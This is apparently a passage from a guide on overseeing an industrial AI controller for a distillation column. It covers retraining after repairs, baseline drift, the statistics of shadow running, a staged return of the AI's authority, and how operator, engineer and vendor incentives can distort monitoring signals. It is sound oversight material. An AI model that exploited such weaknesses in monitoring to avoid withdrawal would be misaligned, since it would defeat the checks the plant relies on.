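Repairing the equipment can make a retrained AI inaccurate. The corroded trays may have to wait months for a maintenance shutdown, so engineers retrain the AI to use 10.4 tonnes of steam. When they install new trays, the column needs 10.0 tonnes again. The retrained AI would then set the steam 4% too high, twice the tolerance, and nearly every adjustment would be an error from the first day. The maintenance plan therefore has to include a change of model and a new period of testing.

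Engineers also need to decide whether the old baseline still applies. It does if they have replaced a faulty sensor with an identical one, but if they have retrained the AI or the column has changed, they have to collect a new baseline because the old readings and settings no longer describe normal operation.

A new baseline can make worse performance look normal. Suppose the accepted error rate starts at 1% and each new baseline sets it 50% higher than the last. After four new baselines, the accepted rate is 5.1%, although no single step was large. The plant should keep its original error limit, such as 2%, as a fixed ceiling. Only the operations manager and the safety engineer together should be able to raise it, and they should record why.

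### What shadow running can show

During shadow running, the fallback controls the column and nobody applies the AI's settings. Engineers therefore have to use a model of the column to estimate whether each setting would have been right, as they do with overridden adjustments.

It is tempting to demand a perfect record, such as 300 error-free checks, but an AI with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test only 5% of the time. A more practical test allows a few errors. If the AI may make at most three in 160 random checks, which take eight days, the chances of passing are:

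| True error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 4% |

This test reliably stops an AI that is still seriously faulty, but it often passes one with twice the normal error rate. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from the normal 1% takes about 790 checks, or 40 days. If the AI is sound, each week without it costs €40,000, so 40 days of shadow running would cost about €230,000, compared with €46,000 for eight days.

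More shadow running would not reveal every fault, because the AI's settings are never applied to the column. Suppose steam has twice the effect that the AI predicts. While the fallback keeps the product on target, the AI has little to correct and proposes almost no change, so it looks accurate. Once it is in control, it overcorrects each deviation and the purity starts to swing. Engineers can check for overcorrection in a simulator, then test the AI on the column within narrow limits.

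The software also has to tell the AI which settings the column received. If the AI wrongly assumes that its last proposal went ahead, it will base later proposals on conditions that never existed.

### Returning one level at a time

Each authority level can reveal faults that the previous level could not. Restoring the retrained AI's authority over the column could take six weeks.

| Stage | Length | Evidence needed to move on |
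|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 8 days | At most three errors in 160 random checks |
| Level 2 | 4 days | Operators understand the recommendations and find no unexplained ones |
| Level 3 | 20 days | Operators catch at least 20 of 40 seeded cases |
| Level 4, narrow limits | 10 days | No repeated swings in steam or purity, including after a change of feed |
| Level 4, normal limits | – | The usual monitoring, with a more sensitive CUSUM at first |

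Random laboratory checks continue throughout the 42 days. By the end, engineers have 840 of them, enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate if the checks are independent. The plant has had most of the AI's benefit since day 12, when operators began approving its settings at level 3. If anyone changes the model during this period, the count of checks restarts because the earlier ones were made on a different system.

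Evidence from one stage only partly applies to the next. A good catch rate at level 3 is a weak predictor of how closely operators will watch at level 4, but the narrow limits at that level reduce the damage if they watch less closely.

Some withdrawals don't need all of these stages. If engineers trace an alarm to a failed thermometer and replace it, the AI and the column haven't changed, so the AI's good record still applies. The AI can return to level 4 once the new thermometer agrees with a second instrument. If a supervisor withdrew only the AI's authority over the steam, only its steam control has to go through testing.

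### Incentives that distort the signals

People who gain or lose by a measurement can change it without improving what it is supposed to measure. Suppose managers think that 12 overrides a day is too many and include the number in operators' appraisals. The AI's error rate stays at 2%, but operators now override 1% of its correct adjustments instead of 3%, and catch 30% of its errors instead of 60%. The override rate falls from 4.1% to 1.6%, which managers may take for progress, but uncaught errors rise from about two a day to four.

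Rewarding operators for every error they catch would encourage needless overrides instead. As with seeded cases, the plant should keep the counts out of individual appraisals. Operators may still suspect that managers look at the names in the log. US aviation partly addresses this problem with a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA, under which the regulator limits the penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report. Keeping an operator's identity confidential is harder in a plant with five crews than in a national scheme.

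Vendors have a stronger financial interest. Suppose a contract pays €2,000 for each day that the AI is at level 4. The first three stages of restoration would cost the vendor 32 days of payments, or €64,000. This gives it a strong reason to argue that the alarm was false. If the contract counts it as uptime, the vendor could also keep the AI switched on with almost nothing to control.

The plant can instead pay 80% of the daily fee during a withdrawal, which reduces the vendor's loss to €12,800. But that also weakens the vendor's incentive to repair the AI quickly, so the plant should cap the number of days it pays at this rate. Or the plant can pay for the steam saved, measured against the randomly timed manual shifts that operators already run for practice, but then the vendor has little reason to care about a rare fault that wastes no steam.

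The EU AI Act leaves part of this conflict in place, because Article 72 has suppliers evaluate whether their own products still comply. Companies that use the AI should therefore keep their own logs and laboratory results instead of relying on the supplier's dashboard.

The plant's engineers and managers can also distort the signals. An engineer who championed the AI may reject a surprising laboratory result or classify an error as a faulty sample. A manager with a target for steam savings may overestimate the cost of withdrawal, which raises the threshold. Software can choose the daily checks at random, and someone outside the project can review every rejected result. These measures cost little, but they work less well if the reviewer reports to the same manager. An occasional audit by another site or an outside laboratory is more independent, but the auditors know less about the column.
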